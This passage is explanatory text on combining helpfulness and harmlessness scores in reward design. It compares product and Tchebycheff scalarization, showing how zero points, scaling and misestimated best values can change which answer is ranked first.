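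Ranking answers by the product of their scores depends on where each scale puts zero. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score, which would not affect the ranking under a weighted sum, changes the products to 30 for A, 28 for B and 0 for C, so A, the dangerous answer, ranks first. Ordinary reward models have no natural zero, so multiplying their outputs is unsafe. Multiplication also fails for negative scores, because two bad scores of −3 have a product of 9. OpenAI's safety score avoids these problems by defining 0 as a severe violation, but a grader that mistakenly gave A a harmlessness of 2 instead of 0 would still raise its product to 20, above B's 16. Doubling every harmlessness score doubles all the products and leaves their ranking unchanged, although with a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β.

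Adding a constant to a score doesn't change which option Tchebycheff scalarization selects, because the best attainable value shifts by the same amount. The selection does depend on the scale of the scores and on knowing their best values. If the developer wrongly set the best harmlessness at 20 in the example, equal weights would select C, and only weights between about 0.62 and 0.77 would select B. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that the best values are not readily available in reinforcement learning and uses a moving estimate. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention* rescales each score by the lowest and highest values seen so far. Both methods change the objective during training, and a single extreme score could distort the rescaling in the second.

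Non-linear formulas also make the trade-off harder to state. A weighted sum has the same exchange rate everywhere, but with a product, a point of harmlessness is worth r/g points of helpfulness, which is 4 for a response scoring (8, 2) and 0.25 for one scoring (2, 8). A Tchebycheff weight of 0.4 doesn't set an exchange rate. On a front without gaps, it makes the shortfall in harmlessness two thirds of the shortfall in helpfulness, so the level of harmlessness depends on what the model can attain. A developer with a firm safety requirement still needs a threshold. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a threshold with the smooth formula by applying the formula only to policies that meet the safety constraints.
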